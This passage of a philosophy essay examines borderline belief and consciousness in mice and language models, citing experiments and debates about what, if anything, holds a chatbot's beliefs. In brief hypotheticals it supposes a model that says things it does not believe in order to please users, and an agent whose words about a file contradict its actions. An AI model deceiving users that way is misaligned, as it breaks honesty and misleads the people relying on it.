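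We can't imagine a borderline case of consciousness, but Schwitzgebel thinks this is no reason to deny that there are any. When we try to imagine one, we try to imagine what it would be like, and there is nothing it would determinately be like. Similarly, if you looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only people who were definitely bald, you would see nobody borderline bald, but the crowd might still include some.

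He gives a similar reply to Antony and Simon. If we can't describe a borderline case, this may only show that we don't fully understand consciousness. People in 1500 could talk about living things without knowing what the borderline cases of life were. Hall also argues that we should not expect to recognise borderline cases of consciousness, but bases this mainly on the logic of vagueness and on how vagueness relates to knowledge. On many accounts of vagueness, nobody can know whether a vague word applies to a borderline case. So if a creature were a borderline case, we could not find out whether it was conscious, and we could easily assume there was a definite answer we had missed.

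Simon could reply that vagueness depends on how competent speakers ought to use a word, so a borderline case that no speaker could ever recognise would not count as vagueness. But Simon allows that we might one day develop words for borderline cases of consciousness, and Schwitzgebel thinks a good theory would help us do this. Schwitzgebel's argument is persuasive for anyone who already thinks that consciousness depends on ordinary brain processes, because these vary gradually. He accepts that someone could reject this dependence instead if they are more certain that there are no borderline cases.

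If Schwitzgebel is right, neuroscientists could explain consciousness without finding an exact point where it begins. They would still have to discover which process matters, and he hopes there is a fact about this. He adds in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes but not others, and might therefore be neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious.

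### The moral status of animals

If it is indeterminate which animals are conscious, it may also be indeterminate how we should treat them. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, distinguishes a mild form of this problem from a radical one. In the mild form, a few species may have been borderline cases of having the right brain structure, because brain structures evolved gradually, but most of our moral decisions would be unaffected. The radical form arises if a posteriori materialism is true, because then it may be unsettled what "conscious" refers to.

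Birch calls the two main candidates F and N. F is a functional property, such as having a global workspace, and N is the neural mechanism that produces F in humans. N probably involves the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved in mammals after they split from other animals. Birds, fish and octopuses might have F, but their brains would have to produce it in a different way. His argument runs roughly like this:

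1. If an animal's interests register in its conscious experience, for example as pain, they deserve higher priority than those of an animal that behaves similarly but is not conscious.
2. Many animals other than mammals have states that represent things as good or bad for them. Whether their interests register in experience depends on whether these states are conscious.
3. It is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to F, which many of these animals have, or to N, which they lack.
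4. So it is indeterminate whether the interests of these animals deserve the higher priority.

For example, the biologist Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injection site, avoided the chamber where they had received the acid, and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. They may well have been in conscious pain if "conscious" refers to F and octopuses have F, but not if it refers to N. A neuroscientist could explain all this behaviour and still be unable to say what priority the octopuses' interests deserve, because there would be no further fact to settle the question.

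This problem may not arise for mice. Birch leaves open that all mammals share N, and in that case mice are conscious whether "consciousness" refers to F or to N. It could still be indeterminate whether they have beliefs. Carruthers would still see a problem for mice, because he thinks the word "consciousness" is indeterminate between having some kind of global workspace and having one organised like ours, and a mouse might have only the first.

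Nicholas Shea thinks that "conscious" refers to whatever property explains why our predictions using the concept succeed, such as the prediction that people are more likely to remember what they consciously perceive. Birch doubts that this helps us choose between F and N, because they explain the same successes at different levels. F explains them in terms of how information moves through the mind, and N in terms of neurons. We could choose between F and N using predictions about octopuses or robots, but we would first have to know whether octopuses or robots are conscious.

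Even if it is indeterminate whether an octopus is conscious, we still have to decide how to treat it. One policy would let each of us treat such animals as conscious or not, provided that we are consistent. Birch finds this disturbing, because an arbitrary choice would determine how we treat a vast number of animals. Another policy is to treat them exactly like determinately conscious animals whenever they might suffer. But if we could save only one of two animals from torture, it seems wrong to ignore that only one is determinately conscious.

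We could instead give extra weight to animals that are determinately conscious. Birch objects that this favours animals merely because they share our neural mechanism. He imagines a species of bird that evolves to think about ethics as well as we do. These birds could form their own concept of consciousness from their own experiences and, by the same reasoning, give less weight to human interests.

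Birch finds all these policies troubling, but he doesn't conclude that a posteriori materialism is false, because rejecting a theory for its bleak consequences would be wishful thinking. He adds that other theories of consciousness may have equally bad problems.

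## What experiments on mice can and cannot settle

Stich thought that psychologists could study the imaginary Fido for years and still be unable to say what he believes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have, however, learned a good deal about what information real rats and mice store, how they use it and which brain cells they need for it. Some of these findings answer questions that can seem to be only about the word "belief".

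### Does an animal keep working for food it no longer wants?

A mouse may press a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing will bring some. Or it may press out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers pressing whatever the result. Experimenters can tell these apart with outcome devaluation, in which they make the food less attractive and then check whether the mouse still presses the lever.

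In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired eating the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing brought something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad.

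Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes used such tests to decide when to credit animals with beliefs. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) had complained that Dennett and the biologist Donald Griffin, who both advocated describing animals in terms of beliefs, gave researchers no good way to recognise cases where such descriptions don't fit. In 1990 she and Dickinson proposed a rule, which they defended against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson 1995). Their rule was that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action results from a desire for some outcome interacting rationally with a belief that the action will cause that outcome. So the animal should act less both when it stops wanting the outcome and when the action stops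 causing it.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tested 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same initial training, some practised for two more days and others for seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another, its fill of the other flavour. The mice with two extra days of practice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven pressed about as much either way.

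Manusky and colleagues then changed the setup so that the drink came every 20 seconds without a press, and each press delayed it. The mice with little practice cut down on pressing, while the others kept pressing and so got fewer drinks. By Heyes and Dickinson's rule, only the mice with little practice were acting on a belief.

In an experiment with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to reduce activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on. Mice with a lot of practice now responded to both changes. They got no drinks during the devaluation test, so they could not have relearned what the lever did then. They must have kept this information but stopped using it before the drug.

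Did the mice believe all along that pressing brings chocolate? They had stored the information, but while they acted out of habit they were not combining it with what they wanted, so they met the Storage condition from the constructed example but not the Flexibility condition. Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case and say that we have already described it. Further research on the striatum might improve the description, but it would not settle whether "believe" covers information that a creature has but does not use.

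The test result applies to one action in one setting, not to the mouse as a whole. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013), the same healthy mice pressed less for devalued food in one setting but not in another, where they had learned to press under a different schedule of rewards. The result also depends on the strain. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026), 20 ordinary mice did not show a significant drop in pressing after long training, but 15 BTBR mice did.

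An animal can also fail the test because it lacks the relevant experience. Rats trained to work for sugar water while hungry don't change how they work for it when they are thirsty, unless they have already had it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats were acting from habit, when they had not yet learned how good sugar water is when they are thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive.

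Heyes and Dickinson deny, however, that we can always rescue an explanation in terms of belief. Pigeons will peck at a light that signals food even if pecking cancels the food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that these animals might still believe that pecking brings food, because they get food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that a pigeon eventually stops pecking, the food returns, and this makes it peck again. Since that food came when the bird was not pecking, it is no reason to think that pecking works.

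Devaluation can also narrow the content. The mice must have stored something that distinguishes chocolate from vanilla, so "pressing brings food" is too broad. But the test doesn't show that a mouse represents pressing as *causing* the drink, as Heyes and Dickinson's rule requires. If pressing merely reminded the mouse of the taste, it would also press less once the taste had lost its appeal.

An experimenter could give the mouse in the maze a similar test by letting it eat its fill of the food in the box. If it then stayed where it was, we would have better evidence that it combines the stored location with its current wants, as Carruthers requires. If it still ran left, we would have some reason to suspect a habit.

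### A fear of a place where nothing bad happened

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box in which nothing bad had happened to them. They used genetically altered mice in which they could label the cells that were active during a chosen period, and the label made these cells respond to light. The experiment had three steps:

1. A mouse explored box A, and the experimenters labelled the active cells in its dentate gyrus, part of a brain region called the hippocampus that is important for memory.
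2. The next day, the mouse got electric shocks in a different box, B, while light switched on the cells labelled in box A.
3. On the following two days, the experimenters put the mouse back in box A or in a new box, C.

Eight mice went through this procedure. They froze in A, as frightened mice do, but no more than usual in C. Six control mice, whose labelled cells did not respond to light, did not show this fear of A. In a second version, 11 mice explored both A and C before the shocks. They too froze only in A, so the shocks had not simply made them nervous everywhere. Nine mice that got the shocks without the light did not freeze in A.

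Switching on a state that stood for A while the mouse was somewhere else changed how the mouse later behaved in A, which supports the representational realist's claim that inner representations guide what animals do. The result also bears on the argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon, whose small network had no part that stored one sentence and not the others. In the dentate gyrus, the cells activated by A and C overlapped by only about 1%, so the experimenters could reactivate one memory without the other. In CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the overlap was about 30%, and the same procedure created no false memory. Memories may therefore be separate states in one part of the brain but not in another.

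The mouse might believe that it got a shock in A, that A is dangerous, or that a shock is coming. All of these are false. As with Malcolm's dog at the oak tree, we could therefore say that the mouse is mistaken without knowing exactly what it believes.

But A may simply frighten the mouse, without the mouse taking anything to be true. Its fear would then be unwarranted but not false. Ramirez and colleagues found that mice also avoided one side of a two-chamber box after similar treatment, so the effect is not limited to freezing, but fear alone could drive an animal away. A version of devaluation would be more revealing. If the mouse learned somewhere else that the shocks had become harmless and then stopped fearing A, its fear would seem to depend on what it expects to happen there.

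It is also unclear how far this applies to a memory of where food is. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review of research on such memory cells, the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories.

### When "belief" means a probability distribution

Neuroscientists who model learning often use "belief" in a technical sense. A belief state is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in.

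In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) looked for signs of belief states in 11 mice. In each trial, a mouse smelled an odour and then got sugar water. In some blocks of five trials it got 1 microlitre each time, and in others 10. The odour was always the same, so the mouse could tell which kind of block it was in only from the rewards. After more than 20 days of training, the experimenters added rare blocks with rewards of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres. They recorded the activity of dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal how much better or worse a reward is than the animal expected.

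On the belief-state model, the mouse uses the reward *r* to update the probability that it is in a small-reward block, following Bayes' rule:

b(small) = P(r | small) × P(small) / P(r)

It then averages the two familiar rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

expected reward = b(small) × 1 + b(big) × 10

As an example with invented figures, suppose the mouse starts out thinking the two kinds of block equally likely, and its sense of how much water it got has a standard deviation of 3 microlitres. If it gets 4 microlitres on the first trial, b(small) is about 0.82, so it expects about 2.6 microlitres next. A mouse that did not distinguish the two kinds of block would always expect the average, 5.5 microlitres. The table gives the surprise when a mouse gets the same reward again on the second trial.

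| Reward in microlitres | Surprise with one kind of block | Surprise with two kinds of block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| 8 | +2.5 | −1.3 |

On the first trial of the new blocks, the dopamine response rose steadily with the size of the reward. On the second trial it no longer rose steadily, and only models with belief states reproduced the pattern. The mice's licking changed in the same way. After the second trial, they licked more in anticipation of the smaller new rewards and less in anticipation of the larger ones.

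This result rules out the idea that the mice had merely learned an average value for the odour. It is relevant to Starzak and Newen's third criterion, that an animal with beliefs revises its view when the evidence changes. It doesn't show that the mice used their estimate to get what they wanted, because the water came whether they licked or not. But in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice had to choose between two options while a hidden state of the task switched at random. Models with belief states best accounted for both their choices and their dopamine release.

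It is less clear what the mouse represents. We describe the two possibilities as kinds of block, but the mouse might represent only that a little water is coming or that a lot is. The same equations would describe both cases. The mouse also does not need to calculate with Bayes' rule. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023) describes artificial neural networks that were trained only to estimate future reward, but they reproduced the dopamine pattern and their inner activity came to resemble a belief state.

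The technical notion of belief makes the ordinary notion more exact in one respect, since it lets us say how sure the mouse is and not merely that it is fairly sure. But a probability distribution doesn't settle what the mouse takes to be true. If the distribution gives the small block a probability of 0.82, the mouse would count as believing that it is in a small block if we required 0.8, but not if we required 0.9. Neither the model nor ordinary usage determines which threshold to use.

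The 0.82 is also a degree of confidence, not a measure of how closely the mouse's state resembles a belief. A skeptic about animal belief doubts that the mouse has states with contents, and the model cannot resolve this doubt because assigning probabilities to contents presupposes that the mouse has such states.

Someone who thinks that believing is just being confident enough could still say that the concept of a belief state sharpens the concept of belief. On the ordinary notion of belief, though, it is closer to a replacement. A neuroscientist who showed how a mouse's brain computes a belief state would have explained how the mouse weighs evidence about the next reward, but she would not have shown that mice have beliefs in the sense in which Davidson denies that they do.

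### Expectations across the whole brain

Representational realists want to know where in the brain a mouse's expectations are. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used data from 139 mice. The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that ran the same experiment. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. In each block of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and then the more likely side changed without warning.

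On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mice could only guess. They were right on 58.7% of these trials, compared with 61.1% for guesses based on the best possible estimate of the odds. Their bias toward turning the wheel one way nearly disappeared when the pattern was easy to see, so they were not merely stuck turning it that way.

Findling and colleagues then tried to read this estimate from the activity of brain cells just before the pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions (about 30%), including regions that handle early stages of vision and regions that control movement. This counts against the idea that expectations enter only late, when the animal makes its decision. It also makes the "belief box" a poor picture of the brain if the box is a place, but realists don't have to think of it that way, since one representation could involve many regions.

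It is harder to say what the signal represents. The best possible estimate of where the pattern will appear would depend on where it had appeared before, but a running average of the mice's own recent choices explained their behaviour better. The signal also reflected the last five or six choices. So it might represent that the pattern will probably be on the left, or that the mouse has mostly been choosing left. When one is true, the other usually is too, because the mice usually choose correctly.

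The signal might also be preparation for turning the wheel. In the same task, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) found activity related to upcoming movements almost everywhere in the brain. Findling and colleagues found that the mice's posture and eye movements could not fully explain the signal. They accept that others might call it motor preparation in some regions and attention in others, but think its properties matter, not the term for it. The signal predicts what the mouse will choose, especially when the pattern is invisible, and it depends on several past choices rather than just the last.

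This is a sensible approach for neuroscientists, but a signal about the pattern and a signal about the mouse's own choices could both have these properties. Unlike Ramirez and colleagues, who switched their labelled cells on or off, the researchers only recorded the signal, so we can't be sure it affects the mouse's choices in every region where they found it.

### Disputes about data and disputes about words

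In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner explains why disputes about what animals represent are so hard to settle. Chimpanzees avoid food that a dominant rival can see. They may represent what the rival *sees*, or only which way its eyes are pointing. Researchers have proposed ever more elaborate experiments to decide between these possibilities, but a skeptic can always list the cues an animal would need to work out what the rival sees, and suggest that it represents only those cues.

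Buckner points out that this argument applies equally to us. We recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, and a horse in a cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, might fool us. It doesn't follow that we can think only about cowish looks, sounds and smells. He concludes that the researchers disagree about what it takes to represent something, and that no experiment will end the dispute until they settle that question. He thinks they should either say which theory of content they accept or stop talking about representation and compare precise models of what the animals do.

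One way to tell a dispute about data from a dispute about words is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from any experiment. If one researcher thinks that mice with a lot of practice have lost the information about the lever, and another thinks that they have stopped using it, they will expect different results when someone quietens the striatum. If they agree that the mice still have the information but disagree about whether it is a belief, they may expect the same results from every experiment. (Someone who thinks that belief is a natural kind could reply that research might still show which states belong to the kind.)

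Whether an experiment can settle a dispute about content depends on the theory of content. Buckner, developing a proposal by Dretske, holds that an animal represents a thing, and not just its present cues for that thing, if it tends to correct its mistakes by learning to use cues that track the thing better. An experimenter could apply this to the mice at the wheel by making their own past choices a poor guide to where the pattern appears. If the mice learned to rely on where it had appeared instead, Buckner would have some reason to say that they had been trying to keep track of the pattern. He would have less reason to say so if they kept averaging their own choices.

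This test can fail to settle what an animal represents when the animal has reason to care about more than one of the candidates. Chimpanzees seem to choose stones for cracking nuts by weight, but Buckner accepts that his approach can't so easily show that they represent weight rather than the effort of lifting, since effort matters to them in its own right. The same problem arises with a mouse's record of how far away its food is. An experimenter could make the short route steep and the long route flat. If the mouse took the flat route, we would know that it cares about effort, but it might have worked out the effort from a record of distance.

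## Whether language models have beliefs, and what would have them

A mouse can't tell anyone whether it has kept track of distance or effort, but a chatbot will answer almost any question. If you tell one that the food is on the left, you can later ask it where the food is, why it thinks so and whether it might be wrong, and get sensible replies.

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write a reply, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on vast amounts of text, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. Current chatbots can also take in images, search the web and run code, and many work as agents, carrying out tasks for hours with little supervision.

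Mice and language models are borderline cases for nearly opposite reasons. The mouse perceives the maze, wants food and acts to get it, but has no language. The model is fluent in language, but it is unclear whether it perceives anything or has lasting goals. It is also hard to separate what the model says from what it does. A mouse isn't trying to tell us anything when it runs left, but a chatbot that writes "the food is on the left" might be reporting what it takes to be true, humouring the user or playing a part.

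Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language, but he might not have thought a chatbot's fluency was enough. He thought we get the idea of objective truth by talking with others about things we can all observe, and a network trained only on text has never observed anything. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace current disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, some of which are older than chatbots.

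### McCarthy's thermostat

In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, that even a thermostat can have beliefs, though only three: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought it most useful for machines whose structure we know only in part, unlike thermostats, which we understand well enough without it.

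Language models fit that description well. A chatbot that has read that the food is on the left can use this to answer a question, plan an experiment or work out that the right-hand side is empty. A thermostat has only one fixed response to each of its "beliefs", like the ants that carry anything smelling of oleic acid out of the nest, and in the constructed example it failed even the loosest test, Storage. So anyone who denies that thermostats have beliefs still needs a separate argument about chatbots.

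### Shanahan on where "belief" belongs

People say their phone thinks they are in the car park, and nobody is misled. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, worries that we forget this is shorthand when we talk about chatbots. In his example, Alice asks Bob and then a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob could check his answer by looking it up, asking someone who knows or arguing it out with a friend, but the simple chatbot could do none of these things.

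Shanahan also distinguishes the chatbot from the network inside it, which only predicts words. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to be the next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true. He accepts that the network contains knowledge, but an encyclopedia also contains knowledge without believing anything.

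In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats. He rejects some readers' interpretation that chatbots can't have beliefs because they merely predict words. He thinks the word's original use is in situations like one where someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes over to look, and then changes what they say and do. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but he thinks the need for caution "gradually lessens" as we add vision, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a real or simulated body.

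Many current systems have moved some way in this direction. An agent might write that a file contains a list of addresses, open the file, find it empty and change its plan, which is quite like going over to look at the pot. Shanahan names no point at which we can drop the caveats, as we might expect if "belief" is vague. The mouse, by contrast, can go and look but can't report what it found.

### Representing the world and acting on it

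Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two. Does a language model have inner states that represent the world? And is it disposed to act in the ways that beliefs and desires would explain? For the first question, they collect five conditions from the main theories of representation:

- The states carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
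- The system reasons with them in ways familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They came about through a process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello has inner states that track the pieces on the board, and changing these states changes its moves. Training counts as selection because it keeps the settings that lead to better predictions, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

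Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a network trained on text can represent cats without having had contact with them, because cats caused people to write about cats, and this writing shaped the network. One thing can also represent another without either causing the other, as a barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Even if the network learned only to predict words, they say, representing the world may be a good way to predict what people write about it. This weakens Shanahan's point about Burundi, because a network might predict the word by representing where the countries are. We would have to look inside it to find out whether it does.

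They find the second question harder. A text-only chatbot can only write, but they think a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs. They worry more that a model's answers are unstable, since slightly rewording a question can change them. Similarly, if a mouse ran left or right depending on the colour of the experimenter's coat, we would hesitate to say it believed the food was on the left.

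Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies without choosing between them. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single agent has a stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. The two replies can't both be right about the same case, because conflicting answers are the sincere views of different agents on the first reply and one agent's lies on the second. So we have to decide what the believer is before we can say whether the model believes what it says.

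Agents give us more evidence about belief because some of the text they produce, such as a command to delete a file, is also an action. If an agent says a file is worthless but copies it before deleting it, we can compare what it said with what it did, as we would with a person.

Others doubt that chatbots say anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, chatbots lack even language, which seemed to be their strong point. But Goldstein and Levinstein had already pointed out that denying models such intentions is itself a skeptical claim about their psychology. Someone who thinks models have beliefs and goals is unlikely to accept it.

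### Confidence and temperature

Researchers often say how confident a model is in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers generally mean this literally. Many want models to be honest about how sure they are, and recognise that a model could give accurate probabilities merely by imitating a careful person. If models have no states of confidence, what these researchers say about a model's confidence is false. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive.

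They also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's confidence if it had any. One method is to ask the model how sure it is, but the program picks its words partly at random, so it may give a different figure next time. Another is to ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. The result then depends on the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The network gives each possible next word *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

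*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" 75% of the time. The same network would answer "yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and only 63% of the time at 2. We could insist on the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. Keeling and Street accept that this choice is not arbitrary, but they see a further problem with treating the network's probabilities as its confidence. These are probabilities that a word comes next, and it is unclear how to get from them to the model's confidence that something is true. The mouse's belief state raised a similar doubt, since having a number for each possibility doesn't show that the mouse takes anything to be true.

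### Chalmers on reading a model's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the more ambitious project of building a system that lists a model's attitudes and their contents as they change. He calls this thought logging. A log might record that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

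The log must record how the model combines concepts, as well as which ones are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. The log must also record the model's attitude, such as belief or desire, because believing that a war has started is different from wanting one to start.

Chalmers would log a model's "generalized propositional attitudes", and he thinks we can do this without first settling whether the model has a mind. The, category includes a mouse's map of places, and a thermostat's representation that it is 60 degrees and its goal of reaching 70. Chalmers can therefore say much of what McCarthy wanted to say about thermostats without calling these states beliefs. He also expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories. Stich would approve, but might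 add that the log would then no longer list beliefs.

A thought experiment by David Lewis is a precedent for the project. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody has that much information about a person or a mouse, but researchers with full access to a language model can record every number in the network at every step. If they still can't tell whether the model believes that the food is on the left, either they don't yet know how to interpret the numbers or the meaning of "belief" doesn't settle the question. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. Theories based on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate, so many philosophers now also consider what information the state carries.

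Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that it believes it. An interpretivist would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Leaving this open helps answer DeVita's complaint, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to AI systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers's account leaves out experience and so largely sidesteps the interesting problem. Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will probably agree. But even quasi-beliefs have to belong to something, and it isn't obvious what that is in the case of a chatbot.

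### One conversation and several possible believers

Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, asks whether a model's beliefs would belong to the network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or the network with a whole conversation.

Ruth tells a chatbot that she has put the food in the left arm of a maze, and it writes a plan for tomorrow's trials that relies on this. She asks whether it has experiences, and it says it has none. She keeps asking it to attend to what it is like to be itself, and many messages later it calls itself Aura and says it is conscious. She then asks where the food is, and it says in the left arm. Meanwhile, her colleague Paul has mistakenly told the same chatbot, in a separate conversation, that the food in that maze is in the right arm.

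| Possible believer | Does it believe the food is on the left? | Does it believe that it has experiences? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | No | No stable answer |
| A machine that runs both conversations | It has been told both left and right | No stable answer |
| The network as it runs in Ruth's conversation | Yes | At first no, later yes |
| A character in Ruth's conversation | Yes, both characters do | The assistant doesn't, Aura does |
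| A character across all conversations | The assistant has been told both left and right | The assistant doesn't, Aura does |

The table assumes that chatbots have beliefs and express them sincerely. Someone who thinks that a single agent is trying to please every user would fill it in differently.

The last part of the story is realistic. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chalmers regularly hears from people who think they have found a conscious being in a chatbot, and that he calls such a being "Aura". The paper distinguishes most of the candidates in the table.

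### The network or the conversation

The trained network was finished before Ruth moved the food, and nothing she writes changes it. It may have standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but it can't acquire one about her maze. Some philosophers would deny it even the belief about Paris. Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence, and the network is fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adapt to new evidence during a conversation. That seems right, but only the network's activity changes as it processes the conversation, so their reply applies better to the next candidate.

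One candidate for what would have the beliefs is the network as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines run it. A particular machine can't be what has them, because a conversation may pass through several data centres and a machine may handle many conversations at once.

Birch (2025) argues that nothing persists through the conversation either, because only the transcript links one step to the next, and a transcript is too little to make one continuing mind. If your doctor left and gave a successor full transcripts of your appointments, you wouldn't say you still had the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the comparison fails when both machines run the same network. For the cases to match, the second doctor would have to be an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and habits, and then it is much less clear that anything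 has been lost.

Beckmann and Butlin add that the transcript is not the only link, because the network also stores intermediate results as it processes each word and draws on them for later words. By their count, the fairly small model Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such links after the first hundred words. Some of what they carry looks like an intention. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state representing "rabbit" was active before it wrote the first word, and it ended the line with "rabbit". If the conversation moves to another machine, the same network usually has to rebuild these results from the transcript, but the rebuilt results are almost exactly the same.

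This reply doesn't work if the company switches Ruth to a different model halfway through, because the new network can't use the old one's stored results. It has to process the transcript in its own way, and might have planned to end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the first believer is gone and a new mind has taken over, one that has read about the food in the transcript. Chalmers holds that we are talking to something tied to the thread of the conversation, which can survive a change of model, so on his view a single quasi-believer has kept track of the food all along.

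### The character

Between Ruth's first question and her last, the chatbot may have changed its mind about having experiences, or one believer may have replaced another. Beckmann and Butlin take the second possibility seriously. They think a few of the characters a model can adopt, including the helpful assistant and perhaps Aura, are stable patterns with their own values and opinions. On one version of this view, the assistant and Aura are two minds in one conversation. On another, Aura is a single mind that reappears in every conversation where the model behaves as Aura.

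They tested how a character persists, using the model Qwen 3 32B in a conversation where it already spoke like Aura. They left the text unchanged but altered the stored results from the model's earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant. Then they asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a "language model" every time with it. This small, preliminary experiment suggests that the character depends on more than the words in the transcript.

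It doesn't show that the character is a believer. A person's personality also has causes in the brain, but we don't treat the personality as a separate person. After an iron rod went through Phineas Gage's brain in a railway accident, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most of us think he was the same man with a different personality. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Gage also kept the same body, which matters for people but has no clear counterpart in a chatbot.

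Inner states that seem to mark answers as true or false can also change with the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 a ready-made conversation about a chatbot's consciousness. By the end, these states had reversed for questions such as whether the model has experiences, but not for general ones such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. We could say that one believer changed its mind on one subject, or that a new character replaced the old one but shares its beliefs about physics.

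Another of their tests is harder to describe as a change of mind. In a script where two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the network's inner states began to swing back and forth after a few turns. Two characters with steady opinions seem a more plausible explanation than one believer who keeps changing its mind, though the network might also have been tracking what each speaker would say.

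A character that a language model plays may not have beliefs of its own. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which models that convincingly played historical figures largely kept their own representations of what is true. So a chatbot that plays Charles Darwin for a history class may be an assistant pretending to be him, much as an actor can play Darwin without coming to share his beliefs.

Keeling and Street think that characters do have beliefs, but that a character's mind isn't inside the network. They compare the character to one in the game Dungeons & Dragons, whom the players sustain together by working out what she would say and do. Like a glider in the Game of Life, the language model's character is what Dennett calls a real pattern, because we can't predict the conversation efficiently without it. On this view, Aura could survive a change of model, but part of what makes it true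 that Aura believes the food is on the left would be in Ruth's brain. It is less clear how this view applies to an agent that works for hours with nobody reading what it writes.

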